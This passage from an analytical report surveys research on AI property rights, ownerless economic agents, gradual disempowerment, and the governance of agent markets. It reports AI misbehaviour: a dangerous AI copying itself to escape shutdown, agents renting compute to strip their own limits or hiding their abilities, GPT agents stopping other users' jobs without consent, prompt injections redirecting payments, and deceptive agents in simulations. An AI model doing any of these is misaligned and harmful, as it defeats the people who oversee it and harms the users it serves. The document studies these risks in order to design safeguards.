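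Salib and Goldstein think people would honour an AI's contracts because people would profit from them. A right not to be deleted only costs people money, so they would be tempted to withdraw it. Like AIs, foreign companies can't vote, but few governments tax them so heavily that their contracts become worthless.

One of their reassurances weakens this argument. If an AI with rights tried to seize power, they expect people to unite against it and take the rights away, and they write that overriding rights granted for human safety has "lower moral stakes" than overriding human rights. That would help protect people, but it makes the promise of rights less reliable. If one rogue system could lead people to take every AI's property, each AI would have a reason to discount future trade, and in the model even a small discount makes attacking the better choice.

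*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues for a compromise in which courts could use due process to balance an AI's rights against human safety, much as they balance human rights that conflict with each other. A law-abiding AI would then be safer than under an owner who could delete it for any reason, and people could still switch off a dangerous one. But a dangerous AI might copy itself before the hearing ends.

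*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should have inalienable ownership of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computing it needs to exist. This would make the promise much harder to break. But if people could never lawfully take that computing away, they would lose one of the simplest ways to stop an AI that turned out to be dangerous.

Mohseni adds that people have a reason to halt AI development if they expect a stronger AI to offer them worse terms later, even when both sides could gain from continuing. A binding promise from the AI could prevent this, but people would have to secure it while they still had something to bargain with.

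### Whether a well-aligned AI needs a bargain

A perfectly aligned AI would have no conflict with people, so they would not need to pay it to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI rights because nobody knows how to align it reliably. They add that even an aligned AI could use market prices to decide where resources would help people most. However, it could do that while trading on an owner's behalf.

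Most systems will probably fall between perfect alignment and complete indifference. Mohseni calculates how much an AI would have to care about people to leave them as well off as before once it no longer needed them. Let α be the weight it gives to their welfare, from 0 to 1. Whatever the bargaining rules, α must be at least

κx ÷ (κx + 0.63)

where κ is how much the AI can produce from all resources, x is the share people need and 0.63 is their welfare before AI. If people need a tenth of all resources, an AI with κ = 10 needs an α of at least 0.61, and one with κ = 1,000 needs at least 0.99. The exact values depend on the units, but they approach 1 as the AI becomes more productive, because leaving people their tenth costs it more and more.

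This result assumes that the AI always has a use for more resources and that people's needs don't shrink as fast as its abilities grow. If either assumption is false, a moderately aligned AI might be safe enough. If both are true, trade can only give people time to solve the alignment problem. The researchers disagree less than they seem to, because Salib and Goldstein don't claim that rights would restrain an AI with nothing to gain from people, and Mohseni doesn't deny that trade can work while AI still depends on people.

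### How people could lose control without a war

Salib and Goldstein mainly want to prevent a violent takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control without a violent takeover, because AI could gradually displace them from the systems that run society. This could happen even if AI never became hostile or improved suddenly.

Mohseni summarises Kulveit and colleagues as arguing that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. An employer that needs workers has to pay them enough to stay, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers can't ignore them for long. If AI could do all this work, people would lose much of their bargaining power. This could happen without anyone intending it, since each company that replaced its staff might be making a sensible decision.

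Kulveit and colleagues conclude that preventing people from losing influence as AI advances would take research, international coordination, extensive regulation and major changes to society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote, and might vote to slow AI down before they lose much more. But they would have to act in time, and governments that had come to rely on AI for growth might resist.

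A ban on AIs owning property wouldn't stop gradual disempowerment. If 1,000 translation agents replace human translators, the translators lose their wages whether the agents own themselves or belong to a company. Ownership does affect who gets the profits. At $18 a day each, the agents would make about $6.6 million a year. If a company owned them, that money would go to its shareholders, who can spend it on what people want. Other people can also tax and outvote those shareholders. If the agents owned themselves, no human would have a claim to the money unless the law taxed the agents.

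Gradual disempowerment is a good reason to limit how much AI systems can own, or to tax what they earn. But it is just as much a reason to worry about a few people owning all the AI. Mohseni similarly argues that whoever controls something AI can't do without, such as computing, keeps their bargaining power, while everyone else depends on how that group treats them.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

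Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, oppose developing fully autonomous agents, whoever owns them. They define these as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits that people set in advance. After reviewing agent products and research, they concluded that the risks to people increase as users give up more control. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, because these offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

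The argument that nobody should build the most autonomous agents requires that at some point the extra risk outweighs the extra benefit, since benefits might rise along with risk. This is most plausible for agents that can remove their own limits, because people may be unable to correct these agents' mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument against fully autonomous agents is a stronger case against Qu and colleagues' Level 4 agent, which rewrites its own code, than against AI ownership, since an agent could be fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense and own nothing. The argument still justifies caution about ownership, because an agent with its own money could rent computing outside its developer's control and remove its limits there.

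Salib and Goldstein don't oppose such a ban. They write that a law against building dangerous, misaligned AI until alignment improves "might be wise, if feasible", but they expect politics and competition between countries to obstruct it. Their proposal assumes that people have built such systems anyway. A government could therefore ban fully autonomous agents and still prepare rights for any that appeared, although announcing those rights in advance might make the ban look less serious.

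### What people might owe an AI

Everything so far treats property rights as a way to protect people. There is also a moral argument that if an AI has interests of its own, it may be wrong to own it and keep everything it earns.

*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) considers AI systems that might or might not be persons. If they are persons, treating them as property is slavery, and deleting one kills someone. If they aren't persons but people give them full rights, real people may make sacrifices for machines. Full rights could also make AI harder to test, because deceiving a system about its situation to see how it behaves might violate those rights.

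Even if an AI had interests, it might not be owed money, because pay benefits someone who can use it to get what they want. An AI that cared only about avoiding some kind of suffering might need protection from cruelty more than money. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) mentions a different reason to let AI hold assets, which would apply even if the AI felt nothing. Courts could fine an AI that held assets, as they fine companies.

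Salib and Goldstein advise supporters of AI welfare not to base the case for rights on consciousness. Philosophers disagree about which beings matter morally, and scientists disagree about which are conscious. People also rarely make large sacrifices for other species, as factory farming shows. Rights that benefit people would be easier to pass, and they would let an AI pursue whatever was good for it without anyone having to know what that was. But this approach protects an AI only while people gain from it, so the case for an AI's property rights would disappear if its work became worthless, even if it could still suffer.

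A company could reward an AI for cooperating without giving it full property rights. It could promise the AI some computing time for the AI's own projects in return for good work. But, as Salib and Goldstein note, the company could break this promise without penalty. The company could instead sign a contract with a human trustee, who would hold the computing time for the AI and could sue if the company failed to provide it.

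## Human control over the market as a whole

Agents could harm people even if they all obeyed their owners. For example, 10,000 companies might each run an agent under Wang's AESP with a spending limit of $500 a day. If a rumour spread that computing would be scarce the following week, every agent might buy some early. Each purchase would be within its owner's limits and look sensible by itself. But together the agents could spend $5 million in a day, and the jump in prices would make the rumour look true to agents that hadn't bought yet. AESP checks only one owner's agents at a time, so it wouldn't alert anyone to the rush.

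Agents could also increase inequality if people with better agents got better deals, and nobody might be responsible for what many agents did together. Neither human control over each agent nor removing the owners prevents either problem.

### Open and closed agent economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent economies by origin and permeability. An agent economy can be intentional, meaning people designed it, or it can emerge as companies adopt agents. Permeability is how easily money, goods and obligations pass between the agent economy and the human one.

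| | Low permeability | High permeability |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A test market whose tokens nobody can exchange for dollars | A supervised trial in which agents buy and sell a town's electricity |
| Emergent | Agents trade mainly with one another because people are too slow | Agents simply join the ordinary economy |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent and highly permeable economy unless something changes. Companies are adopting agents quickly, and shared standards make it easy for agents to deal with one another and with outside services. A company that stops its agents from trading with outsiders loses business, and the market stays open, so low permeability would require many companies to act together.

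The way agents pay supports this forecast. They mostly use stablecoins or bank cards, so any money they lose is money somebody could have spent elsewhere. Nobody is designing the economy as a whole, though Visa, Mastercard and Google are designing parts of it.

The danger of a permeable economy is that a crash among agents would spread to the human economy. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped cause a sudden collapse in US share prices. A similar collapse in x402 payments would hurt few people today because agents spend so little through them, but it would hurt many more if agents handled a large share of ordinary commerce.

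One possible protection is a separate currency for agents, with people overseeing its exchange for ordinary money. If the currency collapsed, people's bank balances would be safer. The separation could never be complete, because an agent economy that exchanged nothing with people would be useless to them. The currency would also restrict only the agents that used it, so an independent translation agent, for example, could keep accepting stablecoins.

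### Equal budgets, unequal agents

Tomašev and colleagues also want to stop rich people's agents from outbidding everyone else's for shared resources. They borrow the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of an auction in which everyone starts with the same budget.

Suppose Farah and Leo both want priority on a shared computer tonight. Farah's thesis is due tomorrow, but she can spare only $15. Leo wants to restore family videos, is in no hurry and is willing to pay $40. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. If their agents bid in dollars, Leo wins and pays $15.

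Suppose the organisers give Farah and Leo 100 credits each to spend on shared resources this month. Farah's agent bids 80. Leo has other uses for his credits, so his agent bids 30. Farah wins, pays the 30 credits that Leo's agent bid, and has 70 left.

Under Dworkin's test, a distribution is fair if no one would rather have someone else's purchases and leftover money than their own. Leo has 100 credits. Farah's slot is worth 30 credits to him, so the slot and her remaining 70 credits are also worth 100 to him, and he has no reason to envy her. Farah doesn't envy Leo either, because she values what she has at 80 + 70 = 150 credits, more than his 100.

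But the result depends on how well the agents bid. If Farah's agent misjudged the slot's importance and bid 25, Leo would win and have 75 credits left. Farah would still have 100 credits, but she would prefer Leo's position, which she would value at 80 + 75 = 155. Equal budgets remove the advantage of being rich, but people with better agents still have an advantage. If people could buy credits with dollars, being rich would be an advantage again.

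Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured the effect of better agents in a market where everyone had the same budget. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. Each agent interviewed its owner, received $100 to spend and bargained on the office messaging system without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

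The researchers also ran three more versions of the market without exchanging any goods. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was $20.05. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

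People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. An agent that overpaid by $2.45 on each of 1,000 purchases would cost its owner $2,450 a year, and the owner might never complain.

Anthropic sells both models, so it benefits if people think the stronger one is worth paying for. Its employees may also know more about AI than most shoppers. But the random assignment makes this good evidence that a better model can get a better price.

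Every agent in the experiment sold a person's belongings and spent that person's budget. An ownerless agent running on Opus would probably bargain at least as well, but the experiment can't show whether it would bargain differently if it had to earn money to keep running.

Agents without owners pose a more basic problem for the equal-budget auction. Each budget belongs to a person, so an ownerless agent has none to spend. If the organisers instead gave every agent 100 credits, an agent with ten identities could bid 1,000. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof of personhood, which shows that a unique human controls an account, for example through an iris scan. This would protect the auction by excluding ownerless agents.

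### When the fastest seller wins

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied a larger but fully simulated market. The Microsoft-led team created up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with an AI agent. A typical customer wanted a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one.

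The researchers scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P

where V is what a suitable order is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set V at twice the average price. If a dish costs $12 on average, a suitable order for $10 scores 24 − 10 = 14. The same dish from a restaurant without live music scores −10.

Some models came close to the highest possible total score when the search tool supplied the three best matches. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Getting 100 search results instead of three lowered the total further, by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

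The agents also tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first, although it was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. These rates don't measure how much customers lost, since the first offer may have been a good one. But if real agents behaved like this, sellers would have more reason to answer faster than to improve their products or cut their prices.

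A marketplace could end such a race by collecting offers for ten seconds and showing them to the buyer all at once. This would work whether or not the sellers had owners.

Some agents were also easy to deceive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always resisted fake awards and planted instructions, but the planted instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the dishonest business. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

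Every agent represented a simulated customer or business, and none learned from earlier rounds. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a seller with no owner would change its tactics after running short of money.

### Separate agents, shared resources

Sellers are supposed to compete, but agents also have to share resources. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested 77 scenarios in which several people's requests competed for the same limited resource. They compared giving each person a separate agent with having one agent serve everybody.

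In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small to run all their jobs. Their messages showed how urgent each job was. The table gives the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible result.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves everybody | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
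| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

Many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four people to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents were too aggressive, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, so a regulator who looked only at the total could miss the harm to the people whose jobs stopped.

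Better rules removed much of the problem. Adding an agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value helped groups of four and eight outperform a single shared agent. In another set of scenarios, agents arranging group meals and trips often paid before reading a message containing someone's request. Blocking payment until they had read their messages made 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs succeed, compared with 45.5% for just retrying.

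The researchers' agents had no money or credits to bid with. An auction with equal budgets might have helped the agents decide whose job should go first, but Paliskara and colleagues didn't test one.

All these agents served users, so the experiment shows that loyal agents can still produce a bad result for the group. It doesn't show whether ownerless agents would do better or worse. The successful fix would be harder to apply to ownerless agents, because nobody has the authority to tell them to follow a lead agent, as an employer can tell its employees' agents.

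### When no agent checks the whole

Even agents with the same goal can fail as a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one Claude agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

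It couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, which gives a minimum average of

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, but only about 1 and 5 points with two less capable models.

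Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix a danger if they found one. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and this explanation fitted less well.

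Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to write a shared safety document and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it.

The agents didn't trade or own anything, and they worked for the researchers, so the study is only indirect evidence about markets. But a similar problem could easily arise in a chain of contracts. Suppose the translation agent hires a second agent to check legal terms and a third to format the lease. Each might do its own job and assume that another had checked the tenant's right to leave. A company that owned the first agent could make it responsible for the finished lease. If no agent in the chain had an owner, the customer would have to require this responsibility in the contract.

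Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law could treat a coordinated group of agents as a single entity, much like a corporation. Victims would no longer have to prove which agent made the mistake. But if the three agents had $500 each and no owners, the group could pay only $1,500 towards a $10,000 loss.

### Six gates between the economies

Donnat makes permeability easier to regulate by dividing it into six "gates". Each can be open, closed or open only on certain conditions.

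| Gate | What it controls | What it could mean for the translation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Ownership, contracts and liability | Whether a customer can sue the agent itself |
| Finance | Payments, accounts, trading and credit | Whether it can borrow |
| Digital services | Platforms, data and communications | Whether it can sell through an online marketplace |
| Physical infrastructure | Robots, logistics and other access to the physical world | Whether it can run a printing machine |
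| Resources | Scarce inputs, mainly energy and computing | Whether it can rent a second server |
| Labour market | Offering services and competing for work | Whether it can accept freelance jobs |

Donnat considers the legal gate logically prior to the others, because law determines who counts as an owner or a party to a contract. That is true in court, but the other gates can work without the legal one. For example, a stablecoin issuer can freeze a wallet without deciding whether its user is a legal person.

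The main claim is that risk comes from the combination of an agent and its access. Suppose the translation agent can launch copies of itself. Each copy costs $500 to set up and, like the original, makes $18 a day. The agent can borrow $50,000 without interest when the finance gate is open, and rent more servers when the resources gate is open. The table assumes there are always enough customers.

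| Finance (credit) | Resources (computing) | Result after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | One agent with $504 in profit |
| Open | Closed | One agent with $504 in profit, and no way to expand with borrowed money |
| Closed | Open | Two agents, since the first has just saved enough to launch another |
| Open | Open | 101 agents that have earned $50,904, enough to repay the loan |

In practice, 101 agents would need 2,020 jobs a day and would probably have to cut their prices. Their number would still grow much faster than in the other three cases. If the agent couldn't copy itself, there would be only one translation agent even with both gates open.

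Donnat describes the same idea formally:

A_actual ⊆ A_pract ∩ A_auth ⊆ A_theor

A_theor is the set of actions the agent's abilities would allow, A_pract the set its access makes feasible, and A_auth the set the rules permit. Under the formula, the agent's actual behaviour, A_actual, stays within what is both feasible and permitted. This holds only if the agent obeys the rules, and Donnat acknowledges that agents can break them. Only the limits on feasibility still constrain a hijacked agent, so refusing it a loan is safer than telling it not to borrow.

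Risk can grow even if nobody takes an obviously dangerous step. In the share-trading example, competition leads the firm to remove its agent's position limits and let it trade derivatives. People still have to sign for the derivatives, which limits the danger. Regulators then allow automated entities to make binding commitments through special companies, and clearing houses start accepting agents' trades directly. The agent can now take on obligations faster than people can follow, although neither the firm's decision nor the regulators' would have allowed this alone. Delaware's proposed AIC might become such a company.

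Gates can respond to such combinations. One of Donnat's sample rules would limit credit for agents that can create sub-agents, unless a verified human principal also signed. Another would cap computing for an agent that can both create sub-agents and change its own methods, and would require human approval for anything above the cap. A gate could also withdraw access if an agent's abilities changed, without waiting for the principal to act.

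That last feature would work on an agent with no owner, but the rules requiring a principal's signature would not. An ownerless agent that could copy itself would therefore never get credit. Its seller or host would also need to know what it can do, but the agent might hide its abilities. The sample rules refer to "high" autonomy but include no way to measure it.

### Who has to obey market rules

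Ownerless agents may always be a small minority. In *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, Yang and Zhai (2025) expect few people to build agents that hold their own resources and aim to survive, because such agents would be risky and have little economic use. But if market rules applied only to owners, anyone could avoid the rules by releasing an agent that has no owner.

The table compares six kinds of rule under the two designs.

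| Rule | Agent under human control | Agent without an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The owner registers it | It could register itself, and the law could punish people who deal with unregistered agents |
| Identity | A verified person or company stands behind its key | Its key shows which wallet it uses, but not who is responsible |
| Access conditions | The owner provides evidence and signs where necessary | Hosts, lenders and marketplaces can refuse to serve it |
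| Circuit breakers | The marketplace pauses its trades | The marketplace pauses its trades |
| Taxes | The owner pays | A marketplace or customer can withhold the tax |
| Separation of powers | The owner can appoint independent checkers | A smart contract can withhold payment until others approve the work |

Rules that stop or tax a transaction can work on an agent that has no owner, but rules that require somebody to explain a decision, repair harm or go to court usually need a person or company. Under Xu's design, regulators would therefore have to rely heavily on the businesses that agents deal with. This makes permeability useful as well as dangerous, because the more an ownerless agent needs human customers, hosts and stablecoin issuers, the more opportunities people have to refuse to deal with it.

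#### Registration and identity

Tomašev and colleagues mention a possible ban on trade with unregistered agents, which would give businesses a reason to check that an agent is registered. Registration alone would prove little, since most of the agents that Xiong and colleagues found on ERC-8004 were placeholders. Signed credentials could add evidence of an agent's skills or completed work, and regulators could revoke them for misconduct. An ownerless agent could hold such credentials too, but it could escape a revocation, as it could a bad reputation, by changing its key.

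#### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker pauses trading when something unusual happens, such as a sudden fall in prices. It applies equally to both kinds of agent, but it requires trades to go through a shared marketplace. If the 10,000 agents in the computing rush bought through one marketplace, that marketplace could stop them all for ten minutes. If they bought directly from hundreds of suppliers, no single supplier could pause the market, and some might welcome the high prices.

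Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers of oversight for markets that move too fast for people to oversee alone. AI monitors look for fraud and other dangers, a second automated system can temporarily freeze accounts or payments, and people decide only the hardest cases. People could still have a large workload. If the monitors flagged 1% of the 11.64 million x402 payments that Jin and colleagues counted in 30 days, there would be 116,400 cases. Even if the second system settled 99% of them, people would have to decide about 39 a day.

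#### Taxes

Taxing an owned agent is fairly simple, because the company that owns it can report the profit. At a 20% tax rate, the translation company would pay $3.60 on its daily profit of $18. If the agent had no owner, a marketplace could withhold the tax, but it would probably have data only on the agent's sales. To collect the same $3.60 from $60 of sales, it would have to withhold 6%. A less efficient agent with $60 of sales and $58 of costs would then pay $3.60 on a $2 profit and lose money.

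*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes progressive taxes to prevent monopolies among agents. An ownerless agent could avoid these taxes by using several wallets, just as it could avoid Xu's limits on wealth. A company could try the same thing, but tax authorities could add up the income of all the agents it owned.

#### Separation of powers

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* also proposes preventing agents from judging their own work. Some agents would write the rules for a job, others would carry it out, and a third group would check the result before anyone could use it. Agents would put up deposits, which they would lose for misconduct. As motivation, the paper cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises and gained wealth 234% faster than honest ones.

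A contract can penalize an ownerless agent by taking its deposit, since the contract already controls the money. However, the agent can't lose more than it deposited. The checkers might also make the same mistakes as the agents they check, especially if they all run on the same model.

The sepsis experiment is another reason to doubt the proposal. Separate reviewers didn't reliably make the teams safer, but one agent with authority over the whole program often did. This suggests that dividing power can also divide responsibility, though it doesn't refute the proposal, because the experiment had no deposits or independent courts. The proposal's author works for the NetX Foundation, whose token the system would use.

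### What governments ask for

Government measures on human control mostly apply to individual companies and systems. Singapore's framework for AI agents covers economic agents, but its advice on human approval is voluntary.

The European Union's AI Act instead regulates AI according to its use. It will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them. High-risk uses include assessing people's credit and screening job applicants, but not ordinary translation or buying computing power. A translation agent could therefore handle a lot of money without falling under this requirement.

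Delaware's draft bill deals with economic agents most directly. It would limit permeability by barring AICs from selling to individuals during the trial, but it would cover only companies that chose to apply.

State laws against AI personhood affect what an agent can legally own, but they don't stop it from using a wallet. An anonymous developer could still release an agent with a sealed key. A government could control that agent only by placing duties on the businesses that host it, process its payments or buy its work.
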